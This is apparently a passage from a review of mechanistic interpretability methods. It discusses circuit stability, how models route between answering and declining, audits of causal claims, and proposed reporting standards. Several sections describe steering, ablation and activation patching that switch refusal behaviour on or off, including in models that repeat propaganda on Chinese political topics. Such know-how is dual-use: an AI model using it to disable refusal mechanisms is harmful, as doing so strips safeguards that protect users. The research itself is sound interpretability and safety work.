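A circuit found on one task may also fail on another because circuits are not unique. Suppose a model can do task A by either of two routes, and only the second also works for task B. If the search on A keeps only the first route, the resulting circuit will fail on B, even though the model has a circuit that does both. Repeating the search or testing B's circuit on A might reveal this.

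Transfer tests show which tasks a circuit is sufficient for, but not whether damaging it would leave the other task intact. Makou and colleagues found a double dissociation between their two rules, but the comparisons between language tasks and between language and arithmetic don't include one.

### Shared heads and extra parts in proofs

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers that write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. An *atomic* problem, such as proving "p and q" from a proof of p and a proof of q, needs one rule. A *compositional* problem combines rules. For example, to prove "(p and q) or r" from the same two proofs, the model has to choose the left side and then prove it as before.

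Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75 per cent of the weights to zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuits, but many heads had the same number of connections. When the software broke these ties by head number, the lists had an average overlap of 0.67, which suggests that the models share a mechanism. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

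The models have 1,024 heads, so the overlap can depend heavily on how ties are broken. If 1,000 heads tie for first place in both models, taking the ten lowest-numbered heads from each gives an overlap of 1, while taking ten at random from each gives about 0.005.

Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.16, almost the same as a random baseline that favoured high-scoring groups. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on the sparse model, the results had an overlap of nearly 0.8, but this was also close to chance, since random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

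The results also depend on the type of graph extracted. One was a compact circuit that preserves the model's answers, another was a wider graph that includes the parts feeding into that circuit, and a third was pruned as far as a fixed limit on the model's loss allowed. These graphs contain different kinds of parts, so their sizes and overlaps are not comparable. For the pruned graph, the ranking of training methods by graph size changed when the limit on the loss rose from 0.04 to 0.08.

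An intervention gave a clearer result than any of these comparisons. Sheng and Fu removed from the sparse model all the components that appeared in the compact circuit for a compositional problem but not in the circuits for the atomic problems it combines. Accuracy on the five compositional tasks fell from 97.5–100 per cent to 29.5–94 per cent, while accuracy on the matching atomic tasks stayed at 99.5 per cent or higher.

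The model therefore relies on these components much more for combining rules than for applying a single rule, though one of the five tasks was barely affected. The evidence comes from a single training run, and compositional problems may be easier to disrupt because they are harder. When Sheng and Fu removed smaller sets of extra components and compared them with similar components from the rest of the circuit, the extra ones were more selective on only some tasks.

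A double dissociation would also require damage that impairs atomic proofs but spares compositional ones. That seems unlikely here, because proving "(p and q) or r" includes the same step as proving "p and q". The compositional circuit is better described as the atomic circuit with additional parts.

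## Routing between answering and declining

Routing means that some mechanism in the model selects which components to use. Different tasks can use different components without such a mechanism. Declining a question is a natural place to look for routing, because a chat model can respond very differently to two nearly identical questions. It names a sport when asked which one Michael Jordan plays, but may reply that it has no information when asked the same about someone who doesn't appear in its training data.

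### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for SAE features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

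They then recorded how often each feature fired on the last token of a name. A feature's score for unknown names is

s = (share of unknown names on which it fires) − (share of known names on which it fires)

and its score for known names is the reverse. They calculated the score separately for the four kinds of name and kept the lowest. A feature that scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs therefore loses to one that scores 0.6 on all four. They also excluded features that fire on more than 2 per cent of random tokens. The winning "unknown" feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the winning "known" feature on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men".

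The features came from the base model, but steering with them also affected the chat model. On 100 questions about unknown names, raising the unknown feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, and ablating its direction made the model decline much less often. Raising the known feature made it decline only slightly less often, although in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player. Ten random features served as controls. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

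The steering vector was about twice as long as the activation vector it was added to, so it dominated the result. Ferrando and colleagues also measured declining narrowly, by searching the answers for stock phrases. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), an audit of the same two features, also counts answers that express uncertainty or reject the question's premise as declining.

### A default of declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku

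Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to say which sport "Michael Batkin" plays. A group of "can't answer" features promotes an apology. This group is on by default because features that fire on any conversation between a user and the assistant activate it. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. Features related to sport promote the names of sports, but more weakly.

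When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group. Raising these features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The same account may explain why the model sometimes invents an answer without any intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline. Recognising a name is therefore different from knowing the answer. Ferrando and colleagues' selection could not separate the two, because the names a model knows facts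 about are mostly names it has often read.

Contrary to one prediction, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Most of the successful interventions needed strengths far above the features' normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Whether familiarity acts as a gate

A gate selects a pathway without supplying its content. Most of the Haiku results fit a simpler arrangement in which two responses compete and the higher score wins. Suppose the sport features give "basketball" 6 points on the Jordan question and each of several sports 2 points on the Batkin question. The "can't answer" features give an apology 5 points, and the known-answer features, when active, as on the Jordan question, subtract 4 of them. The model then answers on Jordan, by 6 to 1, and apologises on Batkin,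 by 5 to 2. Raising the known-answer features on Batkin makes it guess a sport, by 2 to 1. Suppressing them on Jordan leaves the scores close, at 6 to 5, which would explain why the model only sometimes sounded unsure. In this arrangement, the known-answer features do not act on the pathway that finds the sport.

Ferrando and colleagues found what looks more like a gate. In Gemma, some later heads retrieve facts by attending from the end of the question to the name, and they attend more to known names. Raising the unknown feature reduced this attention even for known names, and raising the known feature increased it. A head multiplies what it copies by its attention weight, so a signal that changes the weight controls how much content passes without adding any. But the experiment doesn't show that the reduced attention causes the model to decline. To test that, a researcher could raise the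 unknown feature while holding the attention weights at their normal values. If the model still declined, the change in attention would be a side effect.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, examined how much of a response such a signal controls. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and, just before the first word of the answer, pushed the activation along a direction associated with declining. When the push was 0.9 times the activation's length, 97 per cent of responses opened with words typical of declining, such as "As of", but only 30 per cent declined, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with such words, without steering its activations, led to about the same share of refusals. On questions the model had originally answered correctly, the strongest push changed every opening, but 53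 per cent of responses still gave the right fact.

The match with forced openings was almost inevitable because Kazei pushed after the last layer, where a push can change only the next word. The experiment identifies a direction that produces the opening but can't rule out a gate in an earlier layer. Pushes along three directions, 50 to 81 degrees apart, also had much the same effect, so a successful push doesn't show which direction the model uses. The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is more informative because the push was at layer 19 and later layers could respond to it. Moderate pushes made the model decline 30 to 40 per cent of the questions it had answered wrongly, compared with 3 to 20 per cent for random directions.

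Kazei also argues that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. All 147 of Qwen's refusals concerned events after its training data ended. One SAE feature fired on every refusal and on 49 per cent of wrong answers, but no comparable feature marked the wrong answers. That would fit a model that attempts an answer unless a signal to decline is active. However, the SAE captured only about half of the variance in the activations, so it could have missed a feature for wrong answers.

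Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, directly measured the competition between answering and declining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the highest score of any token that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that begins a refusal. The sign of this margin matched whether the model answered or declined 97.6 per cent of the time. They then divided the margin into contributions from individual heads and MLP layers, and found that a median of 5.2 per cent of these components shaped it. Components that favour declining tended to act later and were often too weak to outweigh the others, so the margin still favoured answering for 27 per cent of unanswerable questions.

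This looks like competition, but any transformer's final scores can be divided up in this way, even if it contains a gate.

The component labels can also mislead. Removing the "commitment-promoting" components made models switch from declining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7 against 3.4 per cent). This is probably because the label depends on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that contributes −1 to the margin on answerable questions and −5 on unanswerable ones gets this label, even though it favours declining on both. Removing it therefore raises the margin on both.

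### Detecting a topic and choosing a response

A model must detect something about a question before it can respond to it selectively, but what it detects may explain little about the response. To study this, Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained a linear classifier on a model's activations to distinguish 24 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China from 24 matched controls.

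The classifier was right every time on its own training data, but it was equally accurate at separating food from technology and at reproducing randomly shuffled labels. With 48 examples and thousands of dimensions, some combination of dimensions will fit almost any labelling. Frank therefore trained it on all but one of the political topics and tested it on the one left out. The table compares the results with human labels for 32 answers per model to questions in Chinese. An answer could have several labels.

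| Model | Sensitivity detected on new topics | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

These accuracies are for each model's best layer, which Frank chose after seeing the results. Averaged over a fixed band of middle layers, accuracy falls to 78.8 per cent for GLM-4-9B and 83.3 per cent for Phi-4-mini. The classifier can still detect sensitivity in all four models, so the presence of that information can't explain why one model repeats propaganda and another gives the facts.

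This doesn't show that each model contains a gate, because the models were trained on different data and may know different facts or have learned different stock phrases. Frank infers routing when an intervention changes the response but leaves detection intact. This definition is broad, because an edit that only raised the scores of certain words at the last layer would satisfy it.

### Why three methods rank heads differently

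In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that connect detection to refusal. Here a "gate" is an early component that influences whether later ones begin to promote refusal, and "amplifiers" are later heads that strengthen the signal. A gate in this sense need not choose between pathways and may carry content.

Frank compared the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on pairs of sensitive and control prompts. The proposed gate is head 17 in layer 17, and its importance depends on the method:

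- **Output attribution** measures how much a head directly raises the scores of refusal words. The proposed gate ranked 149th on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120.
- **Directional intervention** weakens the part of a head's output that lies along the detection direction. The proposed gate ranked sixth.
- **Activation interchange** is activation patching between the two prompts of a pair. Frank applied it to the ten heads that ranked highest by directional intervention, and the proposed gate came first.

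The interchange compared how improbable the control prompt's continuation is under the model on each of the two prompts. Inserting the head's control activation on the sensitive prompt closed 1.13 per cent of the gap between them, a measure of the head's necessity. Inserting its sensitive activation on the control prompt reproduced 0.34 per cent of the gap, a measure of its sufficiency.

Output attribution can easily miss a gate. Suppose a head directly adds only 0.1 to the refusal score, but later heads use its signal and add 2. Attribution gives the head 0.1, while disabling it lowers the score by 2.1. Frank tested for this kind of dependence by disabling the proposed gate, a method called *knockout*. The direct contributions of five of the six later heads tested fell, one of them by 0.028 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.020 to 0.037). Repeating the knockout with other heads in layer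 17 would show whether this dependence is specific to the proposed gate.

But swapping the gate's activation would close the whole gap in the example, whereas it closed about a ninetieth of the gap in Qwen. Frank reports that the product of necessity and sufficiency was 69.6 times the average obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the effects, and that none of 10,000 random trials matched it. This is strong evidence that the effect is consistent across prompts, but it gives little information about its size. Because the statistic is a product, two measurements that were each about 8.3 times their chance level would give the same ratio.

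The other two models that Frank studied in depth had larger effects:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

These results support the claim that each head is one of several early influences on refusal, but not that it decides the response. In Phi-4-mini, human raters counted 33 refusals out of 33 in the unmodified model and 32 out of 33 without the proposed gate, a difference too small to interpret. Many heads could still form a gate together, each contributing a per cent or two, but only an experiment that swaps their activations as a group could show this. Frank left 1,142 of Qwen's heads out of the interchange test, so it may have missed a stronger candidate.

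### Recorded choices in mixture-of-experts models

Learning what an expert does takes an intervention, even when the router's choices are recorded. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested six groups of 16 experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They used the router's choices to assign each group a language or skill, then removed the group. To pass, a group's removal had to harm its own subject more than removing 16 random experts would, and harm any other subject at most a third as much as its own. Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised the prediction error by 1.80 on Arabic and 0.43 on English, while the range for random groups on Arabic went up to 0.64. The Spanish group was borderline because removing it raised the error by 1.29 on Spanish and by a third as much, 0.43, on Arabic. That verdict may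 be too harsh, since 0.43 is within the range for random groups on Arabic. For single experts, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four routing statistics at five layers in each of three models, and none reliably predicted which expert's removal would do more harm. A single expert can still matter. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent.

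### Tests for a routing claim

A gate changes what a pathway contributes, while a competing signal adds its own contribution. To tell them apart, a researcher has to disable the signal and the pathway separately and then together. Let c be the fact-finding pathway's contribution to the score for answering, which is 3 when the pathway is intact and 0 when it is removed. Let s be the familiarity signal, which is 1 when on and 0 when off.

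| Condition | Competition, c + 3s | Gate, c × s |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 6 | 3 |
| Pathway removed | 3 | 0 |
| Signal off | 3 | 0 |
| Pathway removed and signal off | 0 | 0 |

In the competition, removing the pathway lowers the score by 3 points whether the signal is on or off. With a gate, removing it lowers the score by 3 points when the signal is on and has no effect when the signal is off. The comparison has to use scores because the final responses can be the same in both cases. For example, if the competing model answers only when its score exceeds 4, it answers only when both parts are intact, as a gated model would.

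A signal that turns a single pathway up or down would also pass this test. Routing requires at least two pathways, each of which affects the output only when the signal selects it. Disabling the heads that retrieve facts should spoil answers about known names but leave refusals about unknown names unchanged. Disabling the pathway for declining should change only the responses about unknown names.

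To count as a gate, the familiarity signal must also carry no information about the answer. A researcher could test this by suppressing the signal on the Jordan question, then replacing it with the signal from a question about a well-known film. If the signal is only a gate, the model should output "basketball" again. If the output shifts to the film, the signal carries information about the answer.

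Finally, the signal has to affect the response at the strengths it reaches on ordinary questions. Swapping it between matched questions, either alone or as part of a group chosen in advance, should account for most of the difference in response, and swapping random components of similar size should account for much less. Researchers should judge this on complete answers, since Kazei's results show that a model can open with a refusal and still give the fact.

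## What audits of published claims find

To infer a mechanism from an intervention, researchers must assume something about how the rest of the model responds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checked whether published studies state these assumptions. None of the ten papers it examined most closely had a section stating them. Other audits have compared the wording of claims with the evidence behind them, or measured how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search for it.

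### Identification assumptions

A causal claim is *identified* if the evidence and the stated assumptions together leave only one answer. Suppose setting a head's output to zero lowers a model's preference for the right name from 4 to 1. The head may supply information about the name, or only a constant that later layers need. To conclude that it supplies information, a researcher has to assume that zeroing the head removes nothing else that matters. Mean ablation tests this assumption because it keeps the constant. The head supplies information if the preference still falls to 1, and only the constant if the preference stays at 4.

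The drop of 3 points is what Lin and Liu call a validation metric. It measures how much the output changed, but not why. They list what the usual scores leave untested:

| Method | Usual score | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in output | The effect does not pass through a dormant or parallel route |
| SAE steering | Change in behaviour | The dictionary's features are the model's own basic units |
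| Distributed alignment search | Success of the patches | Training found a real correspondence, not an accidental one |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The information is in one place, and the ablation removes all of it |

A single coder examined the ten papers, which covered four kinds of method. Six papers discussed some of their assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three more did so in part. The two that did not, including Makelov and colleagues' study of dormant pathways, were about how such scores can mislead.

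Some of Lin and Liu's coding is debatable. They record no falsifiability test in Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would make their circuit fail. That search tests whether the circuit is complete, which is one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu say the study left unstated.

In a second audit, two coders classified 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. The number of papers counted as substituting a validation score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed on this question for 77 per cent of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed for 57 per cent, with a kappa of 0.26. Neither coder found a dedicated section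 in any of the 30 papers, but they couldn't tell from an abstract whether the main text had one, so this adds almost nothing to the result from the first ten papers.

Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves and say they are not estimating how common the problem is. Even if the ten papers had been a random sample, finding no such section in any of them would be compatible with a quarter of all papers having one. The audit shows only that well-known papers across several methods omit these statements.

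### Wording that outruns the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues propose matching each claim to one of three kinds of evidence. Their refusal example covers the first two: association, which a probe (a classifier trained on activations) can establish, and intervention, which includes patching, ablation and steering. The third is counterfactual and concerns a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt that it answered if the activation had been different.

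Evidence of one kind does not justify a claim of a later kind. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable in practice, but some are easier to test in a language model than in medicine. A doctor can't give the same patient two treatments under identical conditions, but a researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation replaced and compute exactly how that replacement changes the output for that prompt. It is much harder to show that a circuit is unique. Other circuits might produce the same results, so Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate requirement.

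They also audited 186 claims from 50 papers, with the language model Claude Opus 4.5 doing most of the coding under human oversight. For 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording implied a stronger kind of evidence than the method provided. The average was 64 per cent for papers on circuit discovery and 35 per cent for applied work. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

These figures depend heavily on how claims were coded. The audit counted "may encode" as "encodes". When seven language models repeated the classification, their estimates ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The audit also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors treats it as an association. A probing study that says a layer "encodes" plurals would therefore be two levels too strong in the audit but acceptable under the checklist. These inconsistencies are good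 evidence for their conclusion that the field lacks an agreed vocabulary, but not for any particular rate of overclaiming.

Lamsiyah and colleagues, in their SAE survey, set separate standards for different claims. Besides the standards for describing a feature, they give these:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts an outcome | Correlation on training data | Accuracy on new data, compared with a baseline | Wider generalisation and checks for confounds |
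| The feature has a role in the mechanism | Features firing together, or behaviour changing without adequate controls | A targeted intervention with the predicted effect | Counterfactual inputs, controls for SAE error and tests of other pathways |
| The feature controls a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects assessed | Matched baselines and tests of robustness and persistence |

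The moderate standard for mechanisms seems too lenient. Kim and colleagues' steering of the "surprise" feature arguably meets it, because steering raised accuracy as they had predicted. The same experiment falls short of the moderate standard for control, because they reported steered accuracy only for the Countdown game. Yet it is better evidence of control than of a mechanism, since it did not show whether the unsteered model uses the feature. Only the stronger standard for mechanisms addresses that question.

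### How much circuits change when the search is repeated

Even a carefully worded claim about a circuit is fragile if repeating the search would find a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested for this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing an event's end date with a year later than its start.

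Across individual indirect-object prompts, the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. When the effects were estimated from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of only 5 per cent of the mean. But a connection close to the cutoff for inclusion could still enter or leave the circuit depending on which prompts were sampled.

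Méloux and colleagues then repeated the circuit search on three kinds of altered data, using attribution patching with integrated gradients. *Bootstrap resampling* draws examples from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. *Circuit error* is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Average circuit error |
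|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

New examples changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did. This is odd, because one would expect at least as much change if the datasets were the same size. The low error for paraphrases may also be misleading, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, and agreement had the highest errors in the model they give details for.

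The choice of method could matter even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven search settings with the most typical circuit for each task. On the task about years, one setting combined prompts by median instead of sum and replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs instead of means. The resulting circuit had 10 connections, only 3 of which were among the 28 in the typical circuit. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.09 but nearly identical errors, at 0.20 and 0.19. On the indirect-object task, a different gradient estimator reduced the overlap to 0.07. The agreement circuits were more stable, with overlaps above 0.5 in every setting.

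Five of the seven indirect-object circuits had the same error, 0.69, although they ranged from 3 to 12 connections. They may all have done so little that the score mainly reflects how the model behaves with nearly everything ablated. Comparing them with an empty circuit would test this. The results are weak evidence that very different circuits can do the same job equally well, because we can't infer much about how working circuits vary from low overlap between circuits that fail on most prompts.

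### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had earlier tested six known circuits against three strict criteria:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
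- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should usually matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, they added random paths to the circuit.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the tests of independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. Two circuits in GPT-2 small, one for identifying indirect objects and one for predicting years, passed none. Removing about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or about 50 per cent of those in the year circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

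The equivalence test is very demanding. If a circuit scored 3.50 on every sentence and the full model scored 3.56, the circuit would fail because its score was always lower. The equivalence and independence tests can also be too easy to pass. A circuit passes unless the data show a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

A more flexible test compared the published circuits with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. The published circuits therefore contain important parts of the model, but most are not exact or minimal descriptions of how it performs the task.

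### The case for useful but incomplete explanations

Some researchers think that interpretability can succeed without identifying unique mechanisms. Exploratory work turns up possibilities that nobody had thought to test, and requiring full identification that early would discard many of them. A unique explanation may also not exist, as the small logic networks with many perfect circuits suggest. A method that predicts or controls behaviour on new data is useful even if its account of the model is wrong. Marks and colleagues, for example, improved their classifier by removing gender features, whether or not those features are the model's true units.

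In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now prefers *proxy tasks*, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a safety goal. Nanda's example is Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. In a companion post, the team argues that interpretability can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding.

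Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, a feature that controls refusal on English test prompts might promote only English refusal phrases, and so have no effect in French. They point to classifiers built on SAE features that failed on data unlike their training data. But they accept that how precisely features must be identified depends on the use. A linear classifier can work with any reversible linear mixture of the right features, steering needs the right group of directions, and editing one fact needs an individual feature.

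*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that explanations are useful models rather than the one true algorithm, but asks researchers to test them more strictly against alternatives and report their uncertainty. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs because the analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for chance. Similarly, a classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could predict, to some extent, whether film reviews were positive. Correcting for chance would not solve the deeper problem that different explanations can fit the data equally well.

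The pragmatic argument is persuasive for claims about prediction and control, because researchers can test those directly. It does not justify describing a successful edit as the discovery of a circuit. It also does not remove the need for causal explanations, since one aim in the Google DeepMind post is to determine rigorously how to interpret a model's harmful action.

### Reporting practices and their adoption

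Lin and Liu want abstracts to state whether a claim is causal and, if so, how the study identifies it. They want the main text to list each assumption, the evidence for it, what would count against it, and how the conclusions would change if it were false. They recommend that major machine-learning conferences add these requirements to their submission checklists. In their own checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask authors to name the alternatives they have not ruled out and the limits of the claim, such as "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement".

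Other proposals concern stability. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report how much circuits overlap on average and how much their error varies under resampling, and to test other search settings. For automatically generated feature descriptions, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) recommends repeating the evaluation while varying one factor, usually the random draw of examples, before comparing scores.

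*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) includes falsifiable claims in its checklist but acknowledges that perhaps no single paper meets every criterion. Even a completed checklist would not show whether a paper's code works. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tried to run the code behind interpretability studies and found that it often failed to execute.

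*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared platform for replications, criticisms and negative results. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because they used different methods. Lan and colleagues defend the field's free-form beginnings and propose minimal guidelines that researchers can revise as they learn more.

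Adoption is still limited. Lan and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no auditing approach was both widely accepted and consistently enforced, and Barez and colleagues later described the field's standards as still evolving. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assessed whether the claims of four families of methods, including SAEs and probing, are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and concluded that none meets all three criteria. Some studies already use parts of the proposals. Makou and colleagues, for example, repeated their circuit searches. The organisation Second Look Research aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies.
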